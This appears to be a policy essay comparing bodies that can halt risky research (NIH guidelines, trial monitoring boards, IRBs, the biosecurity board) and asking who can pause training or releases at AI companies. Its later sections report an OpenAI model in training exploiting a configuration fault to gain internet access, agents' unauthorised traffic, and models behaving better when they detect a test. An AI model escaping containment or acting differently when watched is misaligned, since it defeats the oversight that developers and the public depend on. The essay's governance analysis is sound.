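The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. The committee proposed rules, and after public comment the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, issued them as guidelines in June 1976. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 for an ordinary laboratory to P4 for a sealed one with airlocks. They also temporarily banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of altered organisms into the environment.

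Fredrickson chose guidelines over legislation. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* explains that scientists would follow guidelines partly out of professional duty and partly for fear of losing NIH money. The committee could only advise, but NIH made following that advice a condition of funding, and few university biologists could work without NIH grants.

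At first the guidelines bound only research that NIH supported, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Other federal agencies then agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded. NIH also extended the guidelines to privately funded gene-splicing experiments at any institution that received NIH money for such work. A breach in one of these experiments could endanger the grants of other researchers there, which gave them a reason to watch their privately funded colleagues.

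The rules could delay researchers even when they were racing competitors. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier molecule that NIH had not yet certified. The scientists said that they destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but outsiders could not verify this.

A more serious case came in 1980, when an American investigator carried out the first gene transfer experiments on humans in Italy and Israel. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) records that he was later censured for misleading regulators and barred from NIH funding. Working abroad did not protect him because the penalty applied to his grants, but it came too late to protect the patients he had already treated.

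Companies had no grants to lose, and Congress considered bills to extend the guidelines to industry but passed none. On an archived page about the committee, NIH said that many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. They had good reasons to do so, including nervous neighbours and the possibility that Congress would still pass such a bill, but they could stop complying at any time.

That gap has remained since NIH ended the committee's review of experiments in 2019. Third World Network (2020), a campaign group critical of genetic engineering, pointed out that an American company without public money for such research could still set its own safety rules, unless it handled one of a short list of dangerous pathogens. In August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace the guidelines. According to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), the new rules would cover biological hazards more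 broadly and apply to all such research at any institution that receives NIH funding. The agency asked for ideas on how to encourage everyone else to comply voluntarily.

### A lay board in Cambridge, Massachusetts

Cambridge, home of Harvard and MIT, closed that gap within its own borders. In 1976 Harvard was planning a special laboratory for gene splicing, which the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, firmly opposed. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted five to four for a three-month "good faith" halt to experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also created a review board to advise it on what to do next.

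Some people wanted supporters, opponents and neutral citizens on the board. The city manager wrote to the council that he had rejected this idea because he feared it would set members against one another (City of Cambridge, 1976). He appointed local residents instead. According to Cambridge Day, they included a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company, a scholar of urban development and a physician, and none had experience in biological research. Cambridge Day reports that the board had seven members, but a student newspaper of the time reported eight.

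The board worked like a jury. It met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* puts the total at 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. Scientists with a stake in the outcome appeared as witnesses, and only people without one could vote. The process took longer than the council had planned. According to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, when the board delivered its verdict in January 1977, the mayor wanted to extend the halt by 90 days, but the council gave him 30.

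The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under rules slightly stricter than NIH's. In February the Cambridge City Council made nearly all of the board's proposals law by a unanimous vote that included Vellucci's. The ordinance required each institution to write a safety manual, submit it to a new city committee and train all its laboratory staff. At first a city panel also had to approve each project.

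The review board, like the NIH committee, had no formal power beyond giving advice. The committee advised NIH, which could cut off its own funding, while the board advised the city council, which could make law for everyone in the city, including a company that had never applied for a grant. When biotechnology companies became interested in Cambridge, the city changed the system to accommodate them. Cambridge Day reports that a 1981 rule replaced the review of individual projects with permits for laboratories that met certain containment and management requirements.

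Cambridge still has an ordinance and a biosafety committee. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), the city manager appoints at least three of the committee's members. Changes to the federal definitions take effect in Cambridge automatically after sixty days unless the health commissioner acts on them.

Nobody knows how Harvard would have responded to a permanent ban. The board gave the researchers most of what they wanted, and a laboratory that disliked the law could have moved across the river to Boston. But the laboratories did hold off on the work for about seven months because of one council vote.

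### Boards that monitor clinical trials

In a large clinical trial, a computer assigns patients at random to a new drug or to a comparison treatment. Ideally neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting which treatment, so the doctors can't easily see whether the drug is killing people. A data and safety monitoring board, usually made up of a few independent physicians and at least one statistician, checks for them.

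The sponsor, normally the drug company, pays the board's members and often chooses them. A statistician who is not otherwise involved in running the trial sends them the unblinded data, which show how many patients have died or fallen ill in each group. The board then recommends that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial, but the decision formally remains with the sponsor.

Like the members of a corporate ethics board, this board's members take the company's money and give advice it may refuse. Unlike an ethics board, however, this board knows more than the company about the question it exists to answer, because the sponsor's managers stay blinded. Nobody at the company can select which deaths the board hears about or prepare a defence before the board reaches its conclusion.

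### A stopping rule agreed in advance

Before the first patient enrols, the sponsor and the board usually agree on what would justify stopping the trial. They need a rule partly because repeated looks at the data make a false alarm more likely. If a drug has no effect, a board that looks once, using the customary 5 percent standard, has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it does. If the board looks five times at evenly spaced points, using the same standard, the chance rises to about 14 percent.

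The statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published one widely used remedy in 1979. Their method sets a very high bar early in the trial and lowers it later, so that the overall risk of a false alarm stays at 5 percent. Suppose that a trial has two equal groups and will end after 500 deaths, and that the board will look after every 100. Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the deaths in the two groups by look $k$. If the drug makes no difference and only a small share of the patients die, each death is about equally likely to fall in either group, and a standard measure of the gap between them is

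$$z_k = \frac{a_k - b_k}{\sqrt{a_k + b_k}}.$$

For five looks, the O'Brien–Fleming limit is

$$|z_k| \ge 2.04\sqrt{5/k}.$$

By look $k$ there have been $100k$ deaths. Multiplying the limit by $\sqrt{100k}$ converts it into a number of deaths:

$$|a_k - b_k| \ge 2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}\,\sqrt{100k} = 2.04\sqrt{500} \approx 45.6.$$

The board therefore needs a gap of 46 deaths at every look. That would be an overwhelming difference after 100 deaths but is a modest one after 500, though still unlikely to arise by chance.

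| Look | Deaths so far | Limit for $z$ | Equivalent p-value | Smallest gap that crosses the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 73 against 27 |
| 2 | 200 | 3.23 | 0.0013 | 123 against 77 |
| 3 | 300 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 173 against 127 |
| 4 | 400 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 223 against 177 |
| 5 | 500 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 273 against 227 |

Suppose the third look shows 175 deaths on the drug and 125 on the comparison treatment, and the board recommends stopping. The sponsor could refuse, but it could not easily argue that a gap of 50 is too small to matter, because it had already agreed that a gap of 46 would be enough. It would also have to keep the finding from the doctors running the trial or tell them, in which case they would withdraw their patients. The regulator, which would eventually receive all the data, would ask for the date of the board's letter, and so would anyone who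 later sued the company.

The limit generally guides the board's decision rather than stopping the research automatically. Members may disregard a gap that seems to have an innocent explanation, or recommend stopping early because of a rare side effect that the rule did not mention. The agreement settles how much evidence is enough before either side knows whom the answer will hurt.

### The torcetrapib trial

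Pfizer had great hopes for torcetrapib, a drug that raised levels of "good" cholesterol. Its main trial compared 7,533 patients who took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 who took atorvastatin alone, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The trial was meant to follow them for an average of four and a half years. Pfizer hired the trial's monitoring board, which compared the two groups every month, according to a 2006 press report reposted by Global Action on Aging.

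In early November 2006 the board formally told the company that it saw no reason to stop the trial. At the end of the month a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to submit the drug for approval, Patient Care Online reported. On Friday 1 December the board reviewed the figures again and found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the other patients, according to Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006). It recommended stopping the trial. Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007) says that nobody at Pfizer had access to the data before Saturday 2 December. By four o'clock that afternoon the company had told the FDA that it was suspending the trial, and that evening it announced that it was abandoning the drug.

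Mail & Guardian's *Pfizer withdraws heart drug* (2006) put the cost of the trial at $800 million. The final paper, published a year later, reported 93 deaths against 59. These counts included deaths that occurred after the board's last review or reached the database late.

The gap the board saw would not have crossed the limits in the table above. For 82 and 51 deaths,

$$z = \frac{82 - 51}{\sqrt{82 + 51}} \approx 2.7.$$

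Patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days, about a third of the planned time. At that point, the O'Brien–Fleming limit would have been about 3.5. A rule like that suits claims of benefit, where a company might be tempted to declare success too early. Boards usually accept weaker evidence of harm, because mistakenly abandoning a good drug harms patients less than continuing to give them a deadly one. An AI panel would similarly need to decide which kind of mistake is worse before it set any limit.

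Pfizer complied within about a day, faster than any AI developer has followed a panel's advice on a project of this size. But it had little to gain by refusing. The FDA was very unlikely to approve a heart drug that increased deaths, and every further month would have added to Pfizer's costs and legal liability. DAIC's *Pfizer Halts CV Drug Trial* (2006) reported the FDA's statement that it fully supported the decision. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether a board can stop a sponsor that still expects to profit from continuing.

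### AstraZeneca's vaccine

In March 2021 another monitoring board used a different method, a warning about a company's data. On Monday 22 March AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine was 79 percent effective at preventing symptoms in an American trial with more than 32,000 volunteers. Live Science's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine data may be outdated, US safety board says* reports that the board warned the company later that day that it might have relied on outdated information. The board also sent the warning to two government bodies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) and the agency that buys emergency medicines.

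NIAID made the warning public within hours. In a statement reproduced in Nordic Life Science's *NIAID statement on AZD1222 US Phase III trial data*, it urged AstraZeneca to review the figures with the board and publish the latest ones as quickly as possible. The board gave a range of 69 to 74 percent in its letter, according to a New York Times report summarised in ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021). Later that week the company published a revised figure of 76 percent, lower than its first claim but higher than the board's range.

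The board did not try to stop the trial and had no power over AstraZeneca's press releases, but it could take its concerns to the US government, which had helped to pay for the trial. NIAID had organised a common monitoring board for several of the vaccines it was backing, so the members did not depend on the company in the usual way. If the board had written privately to AstraZeneca alone, the company might have made the same correction a few weeks later, when fewer people were paying attention.

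An AI panel's charter could likewise name a government laboratory to receive a copy of any warning, provided the laboratory was free to publish it.

### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board decides whether a study of people is ethical enough to take place, whereas a monitoring board follows the results of one trial. In the United States, the review board has the clearest legal power of any panel in this section. Federal regulations allow it to reject a study, demand changes, or suspend one already under way if the researchers break its conditions or participants suffer unexpected serious harm. A university's managers cannot overrule a rejection, though they can turn down a study the board has approved.

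The regulations cover both federally funded research and trials of drugs and devices that need FDA approval, so companies can't avoid them just by using their own money. No comparable rule gave authority to the paid ethics boards at Geron and Advanced Cell Technology.

Many boards belong to the hospital or university whose research they review. Others are businesses that charge for each review, and a study's sponsor can choose among them. Critics object that a commercial board that rejects too many studies will lose customers. Bart Stupak, the congressman who led an inquiry into these boards, worried that researchers were choosing whichever board approved studies most quickly and cheaply. According to BioWorld, he also told a hearing that one board had let a study of the antibiotic Ketek continue without examining reports of fraud it had received, although it had the power to halt the study.

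Stupak's committee asked GAO to test the system. For GAO's *Human Subjects Research* (2009), investigators invented companies, forged documents and made up a surgical gel called Adhesiabloc. The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO* reports that they based the gel on a product the FDA had withdrawn. They sent the study plan to three commercial boards under a fictitious doctor's signature. Two boards rejected the plan over safety questions it left open, and a reviewer at one called it the worst thing he or she had ever seen. The third, Coast IRB of Colorado, approved it unanimously, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*.

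Some months later, Coast worked out that the study was fake and complained about the deception. Its chief executive said in CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation* that the company had a legal and moral duty to report the fraud. By then, Coast had already given a nonexistent company permission to test the gel on patients. Under pressure from the FDA, Coast agreed that April to stop approving new studies, and it soon closed.

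Three boards are too few to estimate how often commercial reviewers fail, and two of the three did their job even though the applicant was paying. But a sponsor needs only one approval. If a board passes a bad study with probability $p$, and a sponsor can approach $n$ boards that judge independently, the chance that at least one says yes is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is one in ten, a sponsor willing to try five boards would succeed about 41 percent of the time. Requiring sponsors to disclose earlier rejections would help, because the next board would know what to look for. The FDA considered such a requirement in 2002 and dropped the idea in 2006. AI developers can also choose their evaluators, and a charter could require them to name every panel or evaluator they had asked about the same model.

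The GAO team also created a fake review board and registered it with the health department. Department officials said they did not check whether the boards named on applications were adequate, even though the law required them to, according to GAO's *Human Subjects Research*. The fake board could therefore have approved the fake study.

### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that someone could misuse. In late 2011 it examined two papers awaiting publication. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The natural virus rarely infects people but has killed about half of those known to have caught it.

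The board recommended that the journals publish the general findings but leave out details that would let someone repeat the work. It had no power to require this. But NIH, which had funded both studies, agreed, and *Science* and *Nature* held the papers back, according to CIDRAP's news article *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies*. CIDRAP is an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. In January 2012 a group of leading flu researchers also announced a voluntary pause in such experiments, and the pause lasted a year.

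The board changed its mind at a meeting on 29 and 30 March. By then the World Health Organization had held a meeting on the research, and the authors had revised their papers and presented further data. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote in favour of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote in favour of publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

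The majority thought the revised papers would not let anyone misuse the research in the near term, since the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and worried that other countries would resent the United States for withholding them. The minority thought the Fouchier paper described a virus as dangerous as the original, and that the benefits were doubtful because existing surveillance could not detect such a strain quickly enough to stop it.

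The health secretary made the government's decision and accepted the majority's advice, according to Medical Xpress (2012). *Science* still had to wait for Dutch regulators, because the Netherlands treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive export that needed a licence. This requirement was the only firm legal obstacle. Both papers had appeared by the end of June.

NIH had paid for the research and also ran the board that was judging it. Michael Osterholm, a board member who directs CIDRAP, complained in a letter after the March meeting that the choice of speakers had favoured publication. That could happen under the present charter, which lets an NIH official call meetings, approve their agendas and adjourn them. Even so, the new data may well have justified the reversal, and the six dissenters were able to put their reasons on record.

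The viruses already existed by the time NSABB saw the papers. The board said in its findings that officials should identify such risks early in the research, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. The government tried this in October 2014 by pausing funding for new experiments of this kind on several viruses while it reconsidered its policy, with the board as its official adviser. It lifted the pause in December 2017.

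The board is now largely inactive. In September 2026, NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* listed five voting members out of a possible 25 and no meeting since November 2024. The page showed a charter from April 2024 that was due to lapse after two years unless renewed, and it recorded no renewal. The board's last listed assignment was to advise on the risks of AI models that could help to design pathogens. Under the U.S. Code's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity*, the health secretary "shall establish" the board, but the secretary can still leave most of its seats empty. In 2025 the health department also ended 75 of its advisory committees, 49 of them at NIH, according to Public Citizen.

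The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued in July 2026, bans federal funding for experiments that make a germ more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. Under the policy, a new independent panel will review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days, and make a recommendation to the agency that would fund them. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declare that their work raises no such concern.

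Under this policy, an investigator who realises that an experiment may fall under the ban must halt it immediately and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. If the investigator fails to recognise and report it, the investigator and the institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Funding agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed instructions, and an earlier suspension of such research remains in force until the new system is running.

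The policy has the same limits as the 1976 guidelines. It only encourages institutions without federal funding to follow the same procedures, and according to a footnote, stopping the research nationwide would require new legislation. The policy also does not ban purely computational work, even when scientists use it to design new forms of a germ, unless the work involves certain foreign organisations or people.

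### Why AI is a harder case

These panels were most effective when someone with the power to enforce their advice was ready to act on it. NIH could withhold grants, and the FDA can refuse a drug and order a company to suspend a trial. A large AI developer gets its money from investors and customers, so it has no grant to lose, and in the United States it needs no general licence to train a model. If a developer ignored a panel's advice, the panel could not use the voluntary White House accord to force a halt.

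A city could pass a law like Cambridge's, but the law would apply only to computers or staff inside the city. A developer can start a training run in another state without moving its researchers. A biology laboratory could move too, but it would have to move its freezers, animals and containment rooms.

Deaths are also easier to count than most of the dangers of AI. Suppose a developer and a panel agree that outside testers will give a model 1,000 sealed tasks each week, and that training will pause if the model tries to get around its network restrictions in more than five of them. The developer agrees to the limit before anyone knows the results, which is the best feature of a trial's stopping rule. But even if the testers saw no attempts in a week, the true rate could be about three in a thousand. At that rate, a million similar tasks a week from the developer's own staff could lead to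 3,000 attempts.

The tests would also measure a proxy for the harm, whereas a death in a trial is the harm itself. A model may behave better when something in the task reveals that it is a test. The panel and the developer could also disagree over whether an action was an attempt to escape or a clumsy way of downloading a file. The panel would have no comparison group either. The torcetrapib board could compare 82 deaths in one group with 51 in the other, but nobody can run the same company for a year with and without a new model and compare the results. The panel would have to act on a forecast of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a reluctant developer could always dispute that forecast.

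The way trial boards handle information is easier to copy. A developer could send logs from a training run straight to an outside statistician, who would prepare the figures for the panel before management saw them. A monthly review by people with no other task might have helped OpenAI understand its agents' unauthorised traffic sooner. The developer would still need to see its own logs to fix faults, so it could not stay as uninformed as Pfizer did.

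Pfizer had nothing to gain by refusing to stop, because the deaths had destroyed the drug's value. In AI, however, the dangerous ability may be what customers want to buy. For example, the ability to find serious weaknesses in computer networks is useful both to criminals and to the people who defend those networks. If a panel found such an ability during a training run and asked the developer to stop, the developer would have to give up a model that had just become more valuable.

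## Who can halt research or a release at an AI company

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board as an outside check on DeepMind's research. This was years before either company had a powerful model. The press first reported the promise, citing unnamed sources, and DeepMind's founders later confirmed it in interviews. Neither company published the members' names or a charter. Later accounts, including Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), describe a meeting in 2015 at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and little or no activity after it.

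The board's powers are less certain. The Economist's magazine *1843* reported in 2019 that DeepMind had secured an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" before the sale, which gave the board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. If so, the founders had negotiated more than a veto. But the report relied on an unnamed source, and nobody has published the agreement.

DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking a separate legal structure similar to a nonprofit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused, and that a group made up mostly of Google executives would oversee the ethics of DeepMind's work. These details also came from unnamed sources, but later events fit them. DeepMind remained part of Google, which merged it with its other main AI laboratory in 2023.

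DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before the sale to Google, when they could still refuse to sign. Afterwards, Google owned the shares and paid for the research, so DeepMind could only make requests.

### Why an outside veto is legally fragile

Delaware law governs OpenAI, Anthropic and most other large American companies. Section 141(a) of the state's General Corporation Law puts a company under the direction of its board, unless the law or the company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, provides otherwise. Directors also owe the company duties of care and loyalty, and must use their own judgment in fulfilling them.

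Suppose a panel orders a stop to a training run that the directors consider safe and worth $2 billion. If the directors obey only because the panel told them to, a shareholder could argue that they gave up a judgment the law requires them to make. If they refuse, the panel needs a legal right to make them comply, which a company's blog post doesn't create.

In February 2024, a Delaware court ruled on a similar problem at Moelis & Company, an investment bank. The company had agreed with its founder, Ken Moelis, that the board would need his written approval for 18 kinds of action, covering most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned shares sued the company. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster ruled that most of these approval rights were invalid because they prevented the directors from directing the company. He added that the founder could have held many of the same rights if the company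 had put them in its certificate of incorporation.

Legislators changed the law within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) has allowed a company to promise a current or future shareholder, by contract, that it won't take certain actions or will first get the consent of a named person or body. The company must receive something in return, and the contract can't include a term that would be unlawful in the company's certificate of incorporation. In January 2026 Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis judgment because the pension fund had sued too late.

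The host of an outside panel, perhaps a university, could use the new section by buying one share in an AI company and signing a contract that bars the company from starting any training run above a stated size without the panel's consent. The panel's members wouldn't need to own shares. The contract would have to cover subsidiaries, or the company could move the run to one of them. But directors still have their ordinary duties under the amended law, and a shareholder might argue that they breached them by signing away such an important decision.

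OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This duty gives directors a good defence if they choose to obey a panel, but it does not oblige them to. Only shareholders with a minimum stake can sue to enforce it.

The table compares the main ways to bind a company.

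| Device | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the certificate of incorporation | Shareholders | Directors and shareholders can amend it together |
| Special share with approval rights | Whoever holds the share | The holder may be too close to the company, or give the share up |
| Power to appoint directors | Whoever holds the power | The new directors must use their own judgment |
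| Contract | The other party | The other party can waive it, and a court may award only money |
| Undertaking to a state attorney general | The attorney general | He or she may decide not to act |
| Statute | Usually the state | It covers only what legislators wrote into it |

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Among large AI companies, OpenAI's committee of directors has the most clearly documented power to stop a release, because two state attorneys general wrote its powers into their agreements with OpenAI.

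OpenAI's safety committee initially had little independence. When OpenAI created it in May 2024, Sam Altman and three other directors sat on it with five employees, and it advised the full board, according to Observer's *Inside OpenAI’s 9-Person Safety Committee Led by All-Powerful Sam Altman* (2024). Four months later, OpenAI replaced it with a committee that excluded Altman and all other employees. Its chair was Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*. The other members were Quora co-founder Adam D'Angelo, retired general Paul Nakasone and former Sony executive Nicole Seligman.

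Some members have outside interests that bear on the committee's work. Kolter co-founded Gray Swan, which sells AI security testing. D'Angelo owns part of the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI in late 2025, according to *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign page critical of OpenAI. A long halt to training could reduce OpenAI's need for computing, so his stake gives him a financial reason to oppose one. The page does not show that the stake has affected his decisions.

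Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and advises the US government on technology, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. METR, which now evaluates OpenAI's training, grew out of a research group he founded, so he may have to judge the work of people he once led.

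In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which is difficult because the committee publishes little about its decisions.

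OpenAI's nonprofit board appoints the directors of the company's business and can remove them. But nine of the nonprofit board's 11 members, all except Kolter and Christiano, also sit on the board of the business. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, said in *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era* that this overlap greatly weakens the power to hire and fire. To replace the board of the business over a dangerous training run, most of the nonprofit's directors would have to vote against themselves or their colleagues.

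Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, says that two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business, so its control "is illusory". He said this before Kolter gave evidence about the committee's work.

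In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed. He said that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that it had met no resistance. His testimony is evidence that the committee has power over releases in practice, though the public does not know which models were involved or how long the delays lasted.

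### Whether the committee can stop training

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025 after California and Delaware agreed not to object. The California Department of Justice (2025) set out its conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. Delaware's similar conditions appear in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025).

Three clauses of the California memorandum determine most of the committee's power. Clause 8 requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. Clause 9 makes the committee responsible for overseeing safety practices "with respect to model development and deployment" and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. Clause 11 lets the committee require safeguards,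 "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model passes the company's own risk tests.

Neither state's conditions expressly let the committee halt anything except a release. One could reasonably argue that it can also stop training. A training run is part of "model development", and starting a dangerous one is an action that concerns safety, so the approval right could apply.

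OpenAI could use the same memorandum to argue the opposite. It requires the approval right to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and the committee's known practice was to review models before release. The phrase "up to and including" also suggests that halting a release is the most drastic measure available. I think the committee could plausibly refuse to approve a training run, but OpenAI's management would have grounds to dispute the refusal.

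OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the contract behind the approval right. Not For Private Gain has asked it to do so, and wants it to explain which decisions count as "safety and security". California should already have a copy, because clause 9 required OpenAI to provide one promptly.

The committee also needs to hear about a dangerous run in time to stop it. Kolter can attend every meeting of the business's board and receives all the information its directors regularly get, but the directors may not hear about a problem that engineers consider minor. There is no public evidence that the committee knew of OpenAI's containment failures before the attack on Hugging Face. The coalition also found no sign that the committee's part-time members have dedicated staff. The memorandum entitles the nonprofit to reasonable staff and resources from the business at no charge, so the nonprofit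 could give the committee staff without new powers.

California can take OpenAI to the San Francisco Superior Court if they disagree over the memorandum, and neither side can end the agreement alone. That makes the committee's authority harder to remove than an ordinary company policy. But OpenAI only has to notify the state before it materially changes that authority. The nonprofit also controls appointments only while it holds a special class of shares, and its board decides whether to give them up.

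An attorney general could go to court if OpenAI released a model against the committee's instructions, but would have a much weaker case if the committee had studied the model and chosen not to object.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust would serve one-year terms and elect their successors. Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement is still not public.

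Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The trustees jointly control one special share, called Class T, which they cannot sell and which earns them nothing if the company does well. This protects them from one conflict of interest when the company's commercial plans are at odds with safety.

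The Class T share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, but they may need the founders' cooperation to do so. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust directly elects three of the seven directors and other shareholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal. The founders are expected to control the committee, and The Standard reports that Anthropic is putting its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on it.

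According to a secondhand summary of the company's filing, the trustees can fill only three of the board's seven seats without the founders' agreement. If the summary is accurate, the trust has less power than people usually imply when they say it controls the board.

Even an undisputed majority would not give the trustees a veto. If they learned on Monday that Anthropic would start a training run on Friday, and they considered it reckless, they could not order the company to wait. They could ask the directors they elected to intervene, but those directors owe their duties to Anthropic and might decide that the run is justified. The trustees could then replace them and hope that the new directors, after studying the evidence, would instruct the chief executive to stop the run, which might be several weeks old by then.

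According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive either. Executives may still listen to the trustees early on because the trustees elect much of the board, but outsiders would have trouble detecting that influence.

Shareholders can also change the trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of them could alter it without the trustees' consent. The seven co-founders now control 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If those votes count towards a change to the trust, and the change needs a share $s$ of all votes, the founders must win over

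$$\frac{s - 0.501}{0.499}$$

of the remaining votes. A threshold of 75 percent would require about half of them, and one of 85 percent would require about 70 percent. Outside investors could not reach either threshold without the founders. The arrangement would therefore protect the trustees from investors much better than it would protect them from the founders.

Anthropic's structure makes it easier for the company to choose caution. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* quotes the company's warning to investors that its decisions could conflict with their financial interests. An investor who knew this before buying shares would have a weak complaint if Anthropic delayed a model for safety reasons. But the executives who run the company are best placed to order such a delay.

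### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped important parts of its research in 2026, and nothing public suggests that an outside body ordered it to. In August it said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it tested its safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company restarted that run on 28 August.

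Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that during the pause researchers could not proceed until their training runs met the company's requirements, however long that took (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). OpenAI had written those requirements and judged for itself when a run met them.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration fault to get limited access to the internet. The company again halted work, suspending training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also held back the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra.

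OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) attributes all of this to the company's own need for more time to meet its safety standards. It adds that such decisions "may be reviewed" with an internal advisory group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee. That wording does not establish whether the committee reviewed or made these particular decisions. Management most likely decided on the pauses in training, perhaps after consulting the committee.

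The committee could have blocked GPT-6.1 Astra if management had wanted to release it, but there is no public evidence that it had to. Its members are OpenAI directors, so even if it had blocked the release, that would not have been a veto by outsiders.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition makes pausing impossible. OpenAI told Help Net Security that its new security requirements had caused significant costs and delays to research, and it accepted these while its rivals kept working. But an embarrassing public failure had just given the company a strong commercial reason to slow down. OpenAI also chose when to resume, and outsiders had no right to see the evidence first.

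No outside adviser or evaluator could have compelled these pauses. OpenAI refused when mathematicians asked it to stop testing advanced problems on private models, and the embedded evaluators can only report what they find. thezvi notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. A court could have compelled a pause, but only if someone had sued and persuaded a judge.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for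 a problem that every major laboratory had found.

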